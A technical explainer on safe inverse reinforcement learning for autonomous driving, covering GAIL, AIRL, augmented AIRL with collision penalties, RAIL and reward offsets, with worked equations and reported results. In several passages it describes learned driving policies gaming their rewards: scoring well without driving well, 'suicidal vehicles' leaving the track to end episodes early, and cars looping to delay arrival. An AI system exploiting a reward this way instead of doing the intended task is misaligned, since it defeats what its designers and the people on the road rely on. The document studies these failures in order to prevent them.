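# Safe inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous driving: safety critics, modified discriminators and regularised rewards

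## How a reward is learned from expert driving, and why the result can still crash

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour. A reward function scores each action in each situation, and IRL looks for one under which the expert's recorded choices are good. Ng and Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In autonomous driving, the expert is usually a human driver and sometimes a hand-coded program that drives well. Engineers use the inferred reward to train a driving policy in simulation.

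Learning a reward from expert driving is appealing because nobody has to write the reward by hand. By 2004, driving was already the stock example of a task whose reward is hard to write. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) noted that it is difficult to state exactly how a driver trades one aim against another. A carelessly written reward can do harm, because learning programs commonly find ways to score well on it without driving well.

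Good drivers almost never crash, so recordings of them contain very little about crashes. In *SHAIL*, Jamgochian, Buehrle and colleagues (2022) described the driving policies that earlier researchers had trained by related methods as "still not collision-free", even in simple settings. Safe IRL covers attempts to fix this at almost every stage of the procedure, from the reward itself to a last check on the manoeuvre the car is about to make.

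### A lane change as a decision problem

Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and reward, treats driving as a Markov decision process. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) give the standard definition in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*: a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a transition model (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

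Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving via Augmented Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulator in which a car in the middle lane of a highway has to move left. The state consists of 44 numbers that give the speed, acceleration, position and lane of the car and the vehicles around it, along with the car's target lane. The policy chooses among five actions. Each action specifies a gap in the traffic, and one also starts the sideways move into the target lane. Ordinary low-level controllers then turn the choice into steering and acceleration.

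A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. In our example, it might assign probability 0.7 to following the car ahead, 0.2 to changing lane and 0.1 to dropping back to a later gap. Reinforcement learning adjusts these probabilities to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards. The discount matters for safety because, with a discount factor γ of 0.95 and five decisions a second, a penalty ten seconds ahead counts for about 8% of the same penalty now.

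### Copying the actions directly

Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to learn from recorded driving, uses no reward. It trains a network to predict the driver's action from the state at each recorded moment. It needs no simulator, and it works well as long as the car stays in situations that the recordings cover.

A small error by the cloned policy can lead to larger ones. Suppose it begins its lane change half a second late and ends up closer to the car behind than any recorded driver was. The network has no examples for that state, so it extrapolates, and its next action may take the car still further from the data. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, call this compounding error and attribute it to covariate shift, the mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the policy brings about.

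Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving*, trained policies on the INTERACTION dataset, which holds recordings of real traffic at 11 locations such as roundabouts, intersections and merges. They then let each policy control every vehicle in simulated versions of test scenes. After ten seconds, the cloned policies had a collision rate of 10.61% and an off-track rate of 5.88%. Policies trained with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), explained below, had rates of 0.65% and 0.23%. Their reward included an added constant, because vehicles otherwise left the track to end the episode early. The cloned policies collided about sixteen times as often as the AIRL policies, even though both were almost equally far from the positions of the real vehicles, with root mean squared errors of 14.35 metres for cloning and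 13.63 metres for AIRL.

This comparison does not show that the inferred reward caused the difference. Unlike behaviour cloning, AIRL also trains the policy in the simulator, where it encounters the consequences of its own errors and learns to recover from them.

### From actions to a reward

IRL looks for a reward under which the expert's whole trajectories score higher than the alternatives. Ho and Ermon argue that compounding error in single decisions is not an issue for IRL, because the reward ranks entire drives. If a policy has drifted toward the car behind, the reward still scores each way of getting back.

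The difficulty is that the answer is not unique. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention the extreme case: a reward of zero everywhere makes every drive optimal, the expert's included. Their remedy was to model the expert as a person who usually, but not always, picks good trajectories. If θ is a list of reward weights and F(τ) adds up the features of a trajectory τ (miles of interstate, number of left turns and so on), then under deterministic transitions

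P(τ) = exp(θ · F(τ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(θ · F) over all possible trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one point of extra reward makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. Among all the distributions that reproduce the expert's average features, this one has the greatest entropy, meaning that it adds no preference that the features do not already imply. An occasional poor choice by the expert does no great damage, because the model gives poor choices a small probability instead of ruling them out.

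To learn θ, the algorithm compares the expert's average feature totals with the averages the model currently predicts, and moves the weights in the direction of the difference until the two agree. Ziebart and colleagues applied this to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On trips held out from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.79% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.38% for a baseline that chose the fastest route. The 22 features described road type, speed, lanes and turns. None described other vehicles, so the learned reward could rank routes but could not penalise collisions.

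Later work mostly uses maximum causal entropy IRL, a variant for traffic that is partly random. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation at the time. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains that "causal" means each action may depend only on past states, not on how the drive turns out.

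These methods are slow because, after every change to the reward, the algorithm has to solve a reinforcement learning problem again to determine how a driver would act under the new reward. Wang and colleagues attribute the limited use of maximum entropy IRL on problems with many state variables to this inner loop.

### GAIL: matching the expert's visits

Ho and Ermon questioned the need to compute a reward when the goal is a policy. They used the occupancy measure, which counts how often a policy visits each state-action pair, giving less weight to later visits. Scaled to sum to 1, it is a probability distribution, written d_E for the expert and d_π for the learner. Ho and Ermon proved that running IRL with no restriction on the reward, then running reinforcement learning on the learned reward, produces a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. One can therefore train the policy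 to match d_π to d_E directly, without first computing a reward.

An exact match is useless in practice. The recordings are finite, so most state-action pairs never occur in them, and an exact match would forbid the learner to enter any of those pairs merely because the data ran out. Ho and Ermon settled for making the two distributions close, by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. In its usual form this is

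JS = ½ KL(d_E ‖ m) + ½ KL(d_π ‖ m), with m = ½ (d_E + d_π),

where KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) over draws from p. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the distributions coincide and log 2 ≈ 0.693 when they have nothing in common. (The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms.)

A classifier can estimate this quantity, which is impossible to compute for a traffic simulator. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a discriminator network, D, to estimate the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. The algorithm repeatedly collects drives with the current policy, trains D to distinguish them from the expert's recordings, and updates the policy to raise the probability that D assigns to its drives. Ho and Ermon's formulas use the reverse convention, with D high for the learner's pairs, but most later work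 uses the one given here.

GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on nine simulated control tasks, none of which involved traffic. On the hardest task, making a humanoid run, it matched the expert, while behaviour cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance.

### AIRL, step by step

GAIL leaves no usable reward behind. Once the learner's driving matches the expert's, the best D can do is to output 0.5 for every state and action, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, and a constant is no guide to anything. Their method, AIRL, keeps GAIL's training loop and changes the form of the discriminator:

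D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)).

Here f is a network that outputs a single number, and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to the action. The program can look up π(a|s), so f is the only part of D that needs training. D exceeds one half when exp(f) is greater than π(a|s), meaning that the action looks more typical of the expert than of the current policy.

The discriminator's training loss is the ordinary cross-entropy of a two-class classifier:

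L = −E_expert[log D(s,a)] − E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))].

The first average is over the recorded pairs and falls as D increases on them, while the second is over the learner's pairs and falls as D decreases on them.

For the policy, Fu and colleagues use the reward log D − log(1 − D), the log-odds that the pair came from the expert. The expression becomes much simpler once one writes out both terms. From the definition of D,

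1 − D = π(a|s) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

so that

log D = f − log(exp(f) + π(a|s)),

log(1 − D) = log π(a|s) − log(exp(f) + π(a|s)).

The last term is the same in both lines and cancels in the subtraction:

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s).

The policy therefore maximises f plus a bonus, −log π(a|s), which is larger for actions the policy is currently less likely to take. The average of this bonus over the policy's own actions is the policy's entropy, so the objective is that of maximum causal entropy IRL, with f in place of the reward.

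Suppose the policy changes lane with probability 0.2 and f is −1 for this action. Then exp(f) is 0.37, D is 0.65, and the reward is −1 + 1.61 = 0.61, so training makes the lane change more frequent. In another state, with a car close behind in the left lane, f might be −3 for the same action at the same probability. D is then 0.20 and the reward is −1.39, so training makes the lane change less frequent in that state.

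When training succeeds completely, the policy equals the expert's policy π_E and D is one half everywhere. The formula for D then gives exp(f) = π_E(a|s), or f = log π_E(a|s). Fu and colleagues identify f with the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. They call such a reward "entangled". It depends on how likely the expert was to take each action under the training conditions, and it can still favour the old behaviour when those conditions change.

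Their repair is to split f into two parts,

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where s′ is the next state. The part with h soaks up the long-term value of being in one state or another, which leaves g free to express the reward proper. Fu and colleagues tested this by training a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then disabling two of its legs and training a new policy on the old reward. With g as a function of the state alone, the new policy scored 130.3. The policy that GAIL had learned on the healthy ant scored −58.8 when moved to the damaged one, and a policy trained on the true reward reached 315.5. The reward carried over, with a good deal lost on the way.

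Driving researchers often leave out the split. Wang and colleagues and Konstantinidis and colleagues both use discriminators with an unsplit f that takes the action as an input, so the reward they recover is closer to the entangled kind.

### Many rewards fit the same safe driving

Any method that learns from behaviour alone faces the ambiguity that Ziebart and colleagues described. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, for any function Φ of the state, leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and Fu and colleagues note that a learner cannot in general use demonstrations to tell such rewards apart. Lazzati and Metelli study the set of all rewards consistent with a given expert, which is unbounded. A reward belongs to the set if it explains the expert's actions in the states the expert reaches, and two rewards in the set can produce different behaviour when the surroundings change.

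Suppose reward A gives one point for every step of steady progress and nothing after a collision, which ends the drive. Reward B is the same but also subtracts 1,000 points for the collision. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, endless steady progress is worth 20 points, so a crash loses 20 points under A and 1,020 under B. As long as the recorded drivers could always make progress without risk, careful driving is the best policy under both rewards, so the recordings are not evidence for one over the other.

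Suppose that in denser traffic, moving into a gap gains the car 5 points but carries a 10% risk of collision. The expected collision penalty is 2 points under reward A and 102 under reward B. A car using A therefore cuts in while a car using B waits, even though both rewards fit every recorded drive equally well.

Neither the maximum entropy model nor the state-only form of AIRL removes this gap. The maximum entropy model specifies which distribution over trajectories to infer from a given reward, but not which reward is the true one. Fu and colleagues prove that state-only AIRL recovers the true reward up to a constant, but the proof assumes that the learned reward already ranks the actions correctly in every state. Recordings without near-crashes cannot establish that this assumption holds in the states just before a crash.

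### Rare crashes weigh little in the match

One might hope that matching the expert's visits would settle the matter by itself, since an expert who never crashes has no crash states to match. The size of the effect is the problem. Suppose that 1% of the learner's visits fall in crash states that the expert never enters, and that the other 99% are spread exactly as the expert's are. In the ordinary states the expert then has a share of 1, the learner 0.99 and the mixture m 0.995. In the crash states the shares are 0, 0.01 and 0.005. The two halves of the divergence are

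KL(d_E ‖ m) = log(1/0.995) ≈ 0.0050,

KL(d_π ‖ m) = 0.99 · log(0.99/0.995) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.005) ≈ 0.0019,

and half their sum is about 0.0035 nats. The maximum is 0.693, so the learner is within about half a percent of a perfect match. (Ho and Ermon leave out the factor ½, which doubles both figures and changes nothing in the comparison.)

A learner that never crashes but spends a little over 58% of its time in the left lane, where the expert spends 50%, has the same divergence. The measure does not distinguish a lane preference from a fault that may kill someone. When the share of time spent in crash states is small, the divergence is about half that share times log 2, whether the crash is a scraped bumper or a head-on collision.

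Measuring by time gives crashes little weight, because a crash is short. If a simulator ends each 50-step episode at impact, a crash near the end of every second episode accounts for only about 1% of all visits. The policy with a divergence of 0.0035 could therefore crash in half of its drives. This example somewhat overstates the problem, because real crashes have a lead-up. If the lead-up passes through states that no expert enters, such as a closing gap at high speed, those states also add to the divergence.

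### What the discriminator can do about it

There is a good reply to this calculation. The policy never trains on the divergence as a single number. It trains on the discriminator's output state by state, and there the picture is much better. For a fixed policy the best possible discriminator is

D(s,a) = d_E(s,a) / (d_E(s,a) + d_π(s,a)),

a formula that *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations* (2020) states for GAIL. In a crash state that only the learner visits, d_E is zero and so is D. AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), then equals log(d_E/d_π), which is minus infinity. A real network outputs some finite negative number instead, but it can be a large one, and reinforcement learning passes the penalty back to the decisions that led to the crash. This probably accounts for part of the low collision rate that Konstantinidis and colleagues found.

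The penalty lasts only while the learner keeps crashing. If 1% of the learner's steps are crashes, a batch of 10,000 steps gives the discriminator 100 examples that it can safely label as the learner's, but at 0.01% it gives only one. When the policy stops crashing altogether, both d_E and d_π are zero in the crash states, the formula becomes 0/0, and the training loss no longer depends on the value of f there. The network still outputs a value for those states, left over from earlier training, and later updates for other states can shift it in either direction. If the value rises far enough, the policy may drift back toward danger and have to crash again before the penalty returns.

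The older linear model behaves in much the same way when a designer includes "collision" among its features. The expert's collision count is zero, so every update lowers the feature's weight by an amount proportional to the number of collisions the model still expects, and the weight keeps falling ever more slowly. This model has an advantage over a neural network because the penalty has its own weight, which updates for lane choice or speed cannot easily disturb, but the designer has to think of the feature beforehand.

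Rare but harmless states raise the opposite problem. A discriminator trained on finite recordings cannot distinguish states that experts avoid from states that nobody happened to record. For example, the recordings may not include a car standing half on the hard shoulder after swerving around debris, and the discriminator can penalise that state as heavily as a collision. Penalising every unfamiliar state would prevent some crashes but also discourage the learner from some manoeuvres that avoid them.

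### A safe policy is not the same as a safe reward

AIRL produces a policy and a recovered reward, and either can be safe without the other. A policy is safe in practice if it rarely crashes in the traffic it will meet. A recovered reward is safe if it is low for dangerous actions, including those the trained policy no longer takes, so that a second policy trained on it would also learn to avoid them.

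A safe policy can come with an unsafe reward because of the leftover values of f in crash states. By the end of training, the policy may have stopped crashing because of penalties that applied halfway through, even though the final f rates a dangerous lane change as harmless. The question of whether the reward is safe hardly arises with GAIL, since *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls it "fundamentally" an imitation algorithm, which constrains where the policy goes and little else. A filter that blocks dangerous manoeuvres before the car carries them out also makes the driving safer without changing the reward. Conversely, a policy trained on a reward that penalises collisions severely can still crash if training ended too soon or the network could not represent the right behaviour.

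Whether the policy or the reward needs to be safe depends on how it will be used. An engineer who installs the trained policy in a car and discards everything else needs a safe policy. One who wants to train a new policy for another city, or to have a planner score candidate manoeuvres with f, needs a safe reward, and a low collision rate for the original policy is weak evidence that the reward is safe. Letting a policy drive and counting the collisions is enough to test it. Testing a reward requires freezing f, checking its values for actions known to be dangerous, and training a new policy on it from scratch, preferably in traffic that the first policy never saw.

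## Augmented AIRL: collision penalties inside the discriminator

When the expert's recordings contain no crashes, a designer can still write a crash penalty by hand. The penalty can go into the policy's reward, where it does not affect how the discriminator trains, or into the discriminator itself. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) put it in the discriminator in their lane-change study, *Human-like Decision Making for Autonomous Driving via Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and called the method augmented AIRL. The study appeared at a robotics conference in 2021 as *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving via Augmented Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

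### Four hand-written rewards

Wang and colleagues wrote four "semantic rewards", each for an event that the simulator can detect:

- 15 for completing the lane change
- −30 for a crash
- −1 for invading the safety margin of another object
- 0.3 for moving sideways

The constants were tuned so that each reward would add up to a similar amount over an episode. For instance, the expert moves sideways for about 58 steps per lane change, so the bonus of 0.3 per step comes to about 17 points, close to the 15 for success. The crash penalty was deliberately made larger than the other terms.

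Each reward also has a weight, which training adjusts. Let [crash] equal 1 if the car crashes at that step and 0 otherwise, and likewise for the other events. The discriminator's score then becomes

F(s,a) = f(s,a) + 15·w_suc·[success] − 30·w_col·[crash] − w_mgn·[margin] + 0.3·w_mov·[sideways],

and F takes the place of f in the standard AIRL discriminator. In the network, the four values enter at the last layer, after two hidden layers of 512 units, and the four weights train on the same loss as everything else.

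Suppose f is 1 for a lane change that the policy chooses with probability 0.3. Without any semantic reward,

D = e¹ / (e¹ + 0.3) = 2.72 / 3.02 = 0.90,

and the policy's reward is 1 − log 0.3 = 2.20. Now suppose that the manoeuvre invades another car's safety margin and that the margin weight is 1. F drops to 0, so

D = 1 / (1 + 0.3) = 0.77,

and the reward is 1.20. With a crash instead, at a weight of 1, F would be −29, D would be practically zero and the reward would be about −27.8.

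The reward fell from 2.20 to 1.20, a drop equal to the penalty. Subtracting 1 from the policy's reward without changing the discriminator would have lowered it by the same amount. Where the penalty is applied therefore matters only because it affects how the discriminator trains.

### Why the penalties went into the discriminator

Wang and colleagues considered the simpler option of training the policy on log D − log(1 − D) plus the semantic rewards. They objected that the designer's values are subjective and depend on the case. They also tried it and reported that it "only helps marginally", but published no figures for it. They suggested that it helps so little because the penalties change the policy but not the discriminator, so the two no longer match.

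Fu and colleagues showed that the score equals log π_E(a|s) when training succeeds completely. In augmented AIRL, this result applies to the sum F, not to f. Suppose the expert chooses a close lane change 30% of the time in some state. The best F is then log 0.3 = −1.20. If the margin term contributes −1, the rest of the network can learn −0.20, which keeps the sum at −1.20. This cancels the effect of the penalty, so the learner still chooses the close lane change 30% of the time, like the expert.

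A penalty added only to the policy's reward doesn't cancel. For a single decision with no later consequences, training settles at learner probabilities proportional to π_E(a|s)·exp(r), where r is the added reward. If the expert makes the close lane change with probability 0.3, a penalty of −1 reduces the learner's probability to 0.3·e⁻¹ / (0.3·e⁻¹ + 0.7) = 0.14, less than half the expert's.

So a penalty inside the discriminator guides learning but doesn't constrain it. It can speed up learning, because the network doesn't have to learn from the data that crashes separate the learner from the expert, and it can shape F in states where data are scarce. Where data are plentiful, the expert's behaviour overrides it. However, f can cancel the penalty only if it can predict the event from the state and action, which is easier for a margin invasion than for a crash that depends on what another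 driver does next. The penalty's limited role fits the method's stated aim, to "improve and stabilize" AIRL's performance. *Safe, human-like, decision-making for autonomous driving* (Liu, 2022), a thesis by the lane-change study's second author, describes the reward augmentation in the same terms and relies for safety on shielding, a formal method that prevents a learned policy from taking dangerous actions.

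### What happens to the collision weight when the crashes stop

The collision weight matters most for safety, because crashes are where the expert's data run out. Differentiating the discriminator's cross-entropy loss L with respect to this weight gives

∂L/∂w_col = 30·E_expert[(1 − D)·[crash]] − 30·E_π[D·[crash]].

The expert never crashes, so the first term is zero. The second term makes the gradient negative whenever the learner crashes. Training moves a weight against its gradient, so every crash increases the collision weight, and with this expert no term in the loss decreases it.

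The push weakens quickly as the weight grows, because it is proportional to D in the crash state. With f = 1 and π = 0.3 as before, a weight of 0.1 gives a crash term of −3, an F of −2 and a D of 0.31. A weight of 0.2 gives −6, −5 and 0.02, so the gradient is about 14 times smaller. The weight will probably settle where the penalty is just large enough for the discriminator to classify a crash as the learner's, and that penalty can be much weaker than the designer's −30. The designer's number mainly affects how fast the penalty grows. Wang and colleagues did not publish the trained weights, so readers cannot check how large the penalty became.

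Once the learner stops crashing, the gradient on the crash weight is zero and the weight stays where it is. This is an advantage over plain AIRL, because later updates about speed or gap choice don't change a dedicated weight. But it solves only part of the problem, because f still contributes to F in crash states and can still drift. If the crash term has settled at −6 and f rises from 1 to 6 in a rarely visited region of the state space, F returns to 0, and a crash there scores as well as a margin invasion did in the earlier example. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every update, would also weaken the penalty, although Wang and colleagues do not mention using it.

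The frozen weight also doesn't measure how bad a crash is, because careful driving is equally consistent with a small crash penalty and a large one. Its final value depends on its starting value, the learning rate and the number of crashes the learner had during training. A planner that used F to weigh a 10% risk of collision against saving a few seconds would be relying on an arbitrary penalty.

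With human recordings, a trainable weight could even take the wrong sign. The gradient for the margin weight has the same form, and when D is near one half it is about half the difference between the expert's rate of margin invasions and the learner's. If human drivers invade margins in 4% of steps and a cautious learner does so in 2%, the weight falls. If it keeps falling, it drops below zero and the "penalty" becomes a bonus for driving too close. This is correct for imitation, since the humans did drive closer, but a designer who added the term for safety would not want it.

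### The simulated highway and its expert

Wang and colleagues avoided that problem by generating their expert data from rules. Their simulator simulates a 500-metre stretch of highway with three lanes in each direction. Vehicles enter at 65 to 80 km/h, with desired speeds of 95 to 110 km/h, and keep gaps of one to three seconds. The controlled car receives a request to change lanes after about 50 metres. Nearby drivers may yield or overtake, but a driver yields only once the car's sideways position and speed put it inside that driver's zone of concern. The car therefore sometimes has to abandon the lane change and return to its lane.

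Ten times a second, the policy picks one of five actions:

- aim for the gap ahead in the target lane, and stay in lane for now
- aim for the gap alongside, and stay in lane for now
- aim for the gap alongside, and start moving sideways
- aim for the gap behind, and stay in lane for now
- follow the car ahead in the current lane

The controllers that carry out the choice also keep a set time gap to the vehicle in front, which would do much to prevent rear-end collisions under any of the learned policies. Wang and colleagues regard the sideways move as the safety-critical one.

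The expert program has full access to the simulator's model of the traffic, so it can calculate where every surrounding vehicle will be at the next step. It moves sideways only if that is safe and the predicted jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) is below a comfort limit, and it picks the gap it can reach soonest. The learners trained on 5,000 of the expert's lane changes, without access to these predictions.

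### Results near the ceiling

Wang and colleagues compared augmented AIRL with plain AIRL, GAIL and two methods that learn from a hand-written reward: trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and TRPO combined with behaviour cloning. The table gives averages for the final models after about 15,000 training iterations. Total reward is a hand-written score for safety, efficiency and comfort. It leaves out the semantic rewards, and the imitation methods did not train on it.

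| Method | Success ratio | Total reward | Steps from request to completion | Steps from first sideways movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 0.46 | 14.89 | 129.78 | 54.86 |
| Behaviour cloning + TRPO | 0.41 | 15.11 | 122.38 | 56.29 |
| GAIL | 0.955 | 15.67 | 77.44 | 55.57 |
| AIRL | 0.99 | 17.58 | 67.54 | 52.53 |
| Augmented AIRL | 1.00 | 22.12 | 65.58 | 58.28 |
| Expert | 1.00 | 24.21 | 67.74 | 58.18 |

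Augmented AIRL succeeded every time, to the precision of the table, but plain AIRL succeeded 99% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Most of the improvement over GAIL therefore came from AIRL's form of discriminator, not from the penalties. GAIL's success ratio also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.071, even though the network sizes and expert data were the same. This comparison illustrates the sensitivity to discriminator design that a survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), lists among the weaknesses of adversarial imitation.

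The tests after training can't distinguish 0.99 from 1.00 either. Wang and colleagues ran 50 episodes for each of five saved versions of every model. A policy that succeeds in all 50 could still have a true failure rate of almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

The success ratio is the number of successful lane changes divided by the number of attempts, so it does not distinguish a crash from a car that never found a gap. TRPO's failures look more like hesitation, as its cars took almost twice as long as the expert on average. A ratio of 1.00 means that few if any attempts ended in a crash, but the 1% of failures under plain AIRL could be all crashes or none. A lane change that forced another driver to brake hard could also count as a success. Wang and colleagues penalise collisions and margin invasions but did not report either separately.

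The total reward is better evidence for the method. Plain AIRL fell 6.63 points short of the expert and augmented AIRL only 2.09, so the semantic rewards closed about two thirds of the gap. But the score mixes safety with efficiency and comfort, and the timing figures suggest that some of the gain was in efficiency. Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives the average wait before the car starts to move sideways, provided that few cars turned back halfway. This wait was about 1.5 seconds for AIRL, 1.0 for the expert and 0.7 for augmented AIRL. A bonus for moving sideways would shorten it. Wang and colleagues added all four rewards at once, so we can't tell how much the crash penalty contributed.

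The discriminator's final loss was 0.694 for plain AIRL and 0.625 for augmented AIRL. A classifier that always assigns both classes equal probability has an average loss of log 2, or about 0.693. If Wang and colleagues averaged the loss over the two classes, as the figure for plain AIRL suggests, the plain discriminator could no longer distinguish the learner from the expert, while the augmented one still could to a small degree. Yet the augmented policy was closer to the expert in total reward. The semantic inputs may have let the augmented discriminator detect differences that the plain one missed, which would have given the policy more to learn from.

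### Fixed penalties on the policy's reward

*Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) had already used the approach that Wang and colleagues rejected. It introduced reward augmented imitation learning (RAIL), which subtracts fixed penalties from the policy's reward and leaves the discriminator's training unchanged. The aim was to simulate realistic traffic for testing self-driving cars. RAIL builds on PS-GAIL, a version of GAIL in which one shared policy drives many cars at once, from *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation* (Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues, 2018).

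RAIL's penalty is R for a collision, R for driving at least 10 centimetres off the road and R/2 for braking harder than 3 m/s². If several apply at once, only the largest counts. In a smoother version, the off-road penalty grows from zero over the last half metre before the road's edge, and the braking penalty grows from zero between 2 and 3 m/s², which gives the learner some warning before the event. The collision penalty stays abrupt. After trying values between 0 and 5,000, Bhattacharyya and colleagues chose R = 2,000 for the abrupt version and 1,000 for the smooth one.

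These are very large numbers. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020) rescaled the discriminator's rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before updating the policy, according to their longer account of the work, *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. If the penalty is added after this rescaling, one collision outweighs any amount of realistic driving in a 20-second scene, which makes the penalty close to a ban.

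The experiments used recordings of traffic on US Highway 101 in Los Angeles. Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained on the first 15 minutes, then let the policy drive 100 cars at a time in scenes from the remaining 30 minutes. RAIL had fewer collisions, less off-road driving and less hard braking than PS-GAIL. Both papers present these results as bar charts and give no rates in the text, so the size of the reductions is hard to state.

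Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties themselves could explain these reductions, since they target the same three behaviours. Their other results are more informative. RAIL's cars also stayed closer to the recorded positions and speeds, and their lane changes and following gaps were closer to those of human drivers, although no penalty covered either. Keeping the cars out of collisions apparently made the rest of the traffic more realistic.

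They also proved that, under ideal conditions, forbidding certain actions doesn't stop the learner from matching the expert, as long as the expert never takes those actions. That assumption is reasonable for collisions and leaving the road, but less so for hard braking, which drivers sometimes use to avoid a crash. Where the expert does brake hard, a fixed penalty permanently keeps the learner from matching the expert, whereas a trainable weight inside the discriminator would adapt to the data. This is a fault in simulated traffic, because it makes the drivers less human, but a designer who wants a policy safer than the experts it learns from needs a penalty that the data can't cancel.

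Later work from the driverless-car company Waymo supports fixed penalties, using larger and harder driving data. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) combined behaviour cloning with reinforcement learning on a simple reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Waymo reported over 38% fewer safety events in the most difficult scenarios than with imitation alone. Cars trained with MGAIL, a variant of GAIL used for comparison, clipped other vehicles more often. The researchers hypothesised that imitation without an explicit collision penalty is not sensitive to small collisions during otherwise realistic driving. This fits the fact that a brief crash has little effect on how closely a car's driving matches the expert's. In a small sample of failures, however, other road users hit the cars trained with the collision reward more often than they hit MGAIL's.

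## An adaptive reward offset for learned driver models

A designer can also reduce collisions by adding the same constant to the policy's reward at every step. This works because simulators usually end an episode, or remove the car, when it crashes. The car then collects no further reward, so surviving increases its total reward only if the average reward is positive.

*Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard programming interface for such simulators, sets out how algorithms usually count reward when an episode ends. After a terminal state such as a crash, the algorithm counts all later reward as zero. When a time limit ends the episode, the algorithm adds an estimate of the later reward, because the car could have driven on.

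### When crashing pays

Suppose a car receives −0.5 at every step, with no discounting. Finishing an episode of 100 steps earns −50, while crashing at step 10 earns −5. Reinforcement learning maximises total reward, so the car will learn to crash early, a problem called termination bias.

AIRL's reward is the log-odds that an action came from the expert. It is negative whenever the discriminator correctly identifies the learner, which is easy early in training. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) noted in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that AIRL learners therefore commonly ended their episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

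Rewards that are always positive have the opposite effect, called survival bias. At +0.5 a step, the full episode earns 50 and the early crash earns 5, so the car avoids crashing. But reaching the destination may also end the episode, in which case a car that arrives at step 60 earns 30 and one that delays until step 100 earns 50. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, analysed the discounted case, with a fixed positive reward for each expert action and zero for any other. A learner that follows the expert almost to the goal and then loops forever scores higher than the expert whenever the discount factor is above 0.618, and driving studies typically use 0.95 or more.

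A negative reward is useful when the only way to end the episode is to succeed. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) gave their reinforcement learning baselines −1 per step on robot-arm tasks to make the arm finish quickly. In driving, a crash also ends the episode, usually sooner than success would, so a negative reward can encourage the model to crash.

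AIRL's reward can take either sign, and Jena and colleagues argued that this frees it from both biases. Their argument assumes a perfect discriminator that gives +R for each expert action and −R for every other action. Following the expert's route then earns more than any early exit, but this only helps a learner that can already follow the route. A learner that picks the expert's action 30% of the time averages −0.4R per step, so its total is −20R if it drives for 50 steps but only −R if it leaves the road at once. Jena and colleagues tested their claim in small grid worlds where the expert needed about ten steps, and the reward worked well there. Driving episodes are longer and the controls are continuous, so an untrained policy must improve much more before staying on the road earns more than leaving it.

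### A constant of 5, and noise on the expert's actions

Konstantinidis and colleagues encountered termination bias in their February 2025 study, *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving*. They wanted to predict how surrounding traffic would respond to an automated car's plan, so they trained AIRL driver models to control the other vehicles. They report that with the original reward, "suicidal vehicles" left the track immediately. Driving off the road is a quick way for most cars to end an episode, since the edge is always nearby and a collision requires another vehicle.

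They remedied this by adding a constant c = 5 to the policy's reward at every step. With their discount factor of 0.95, receiving this constant forever is worth 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100, which a car forfeits when it crashes or leaves the track. Their AIRL policies, which had low collision and off-track rates, were trained with this constant. They published no rates for c = 0 or any other value, so it is unknown how much the constant contributed.

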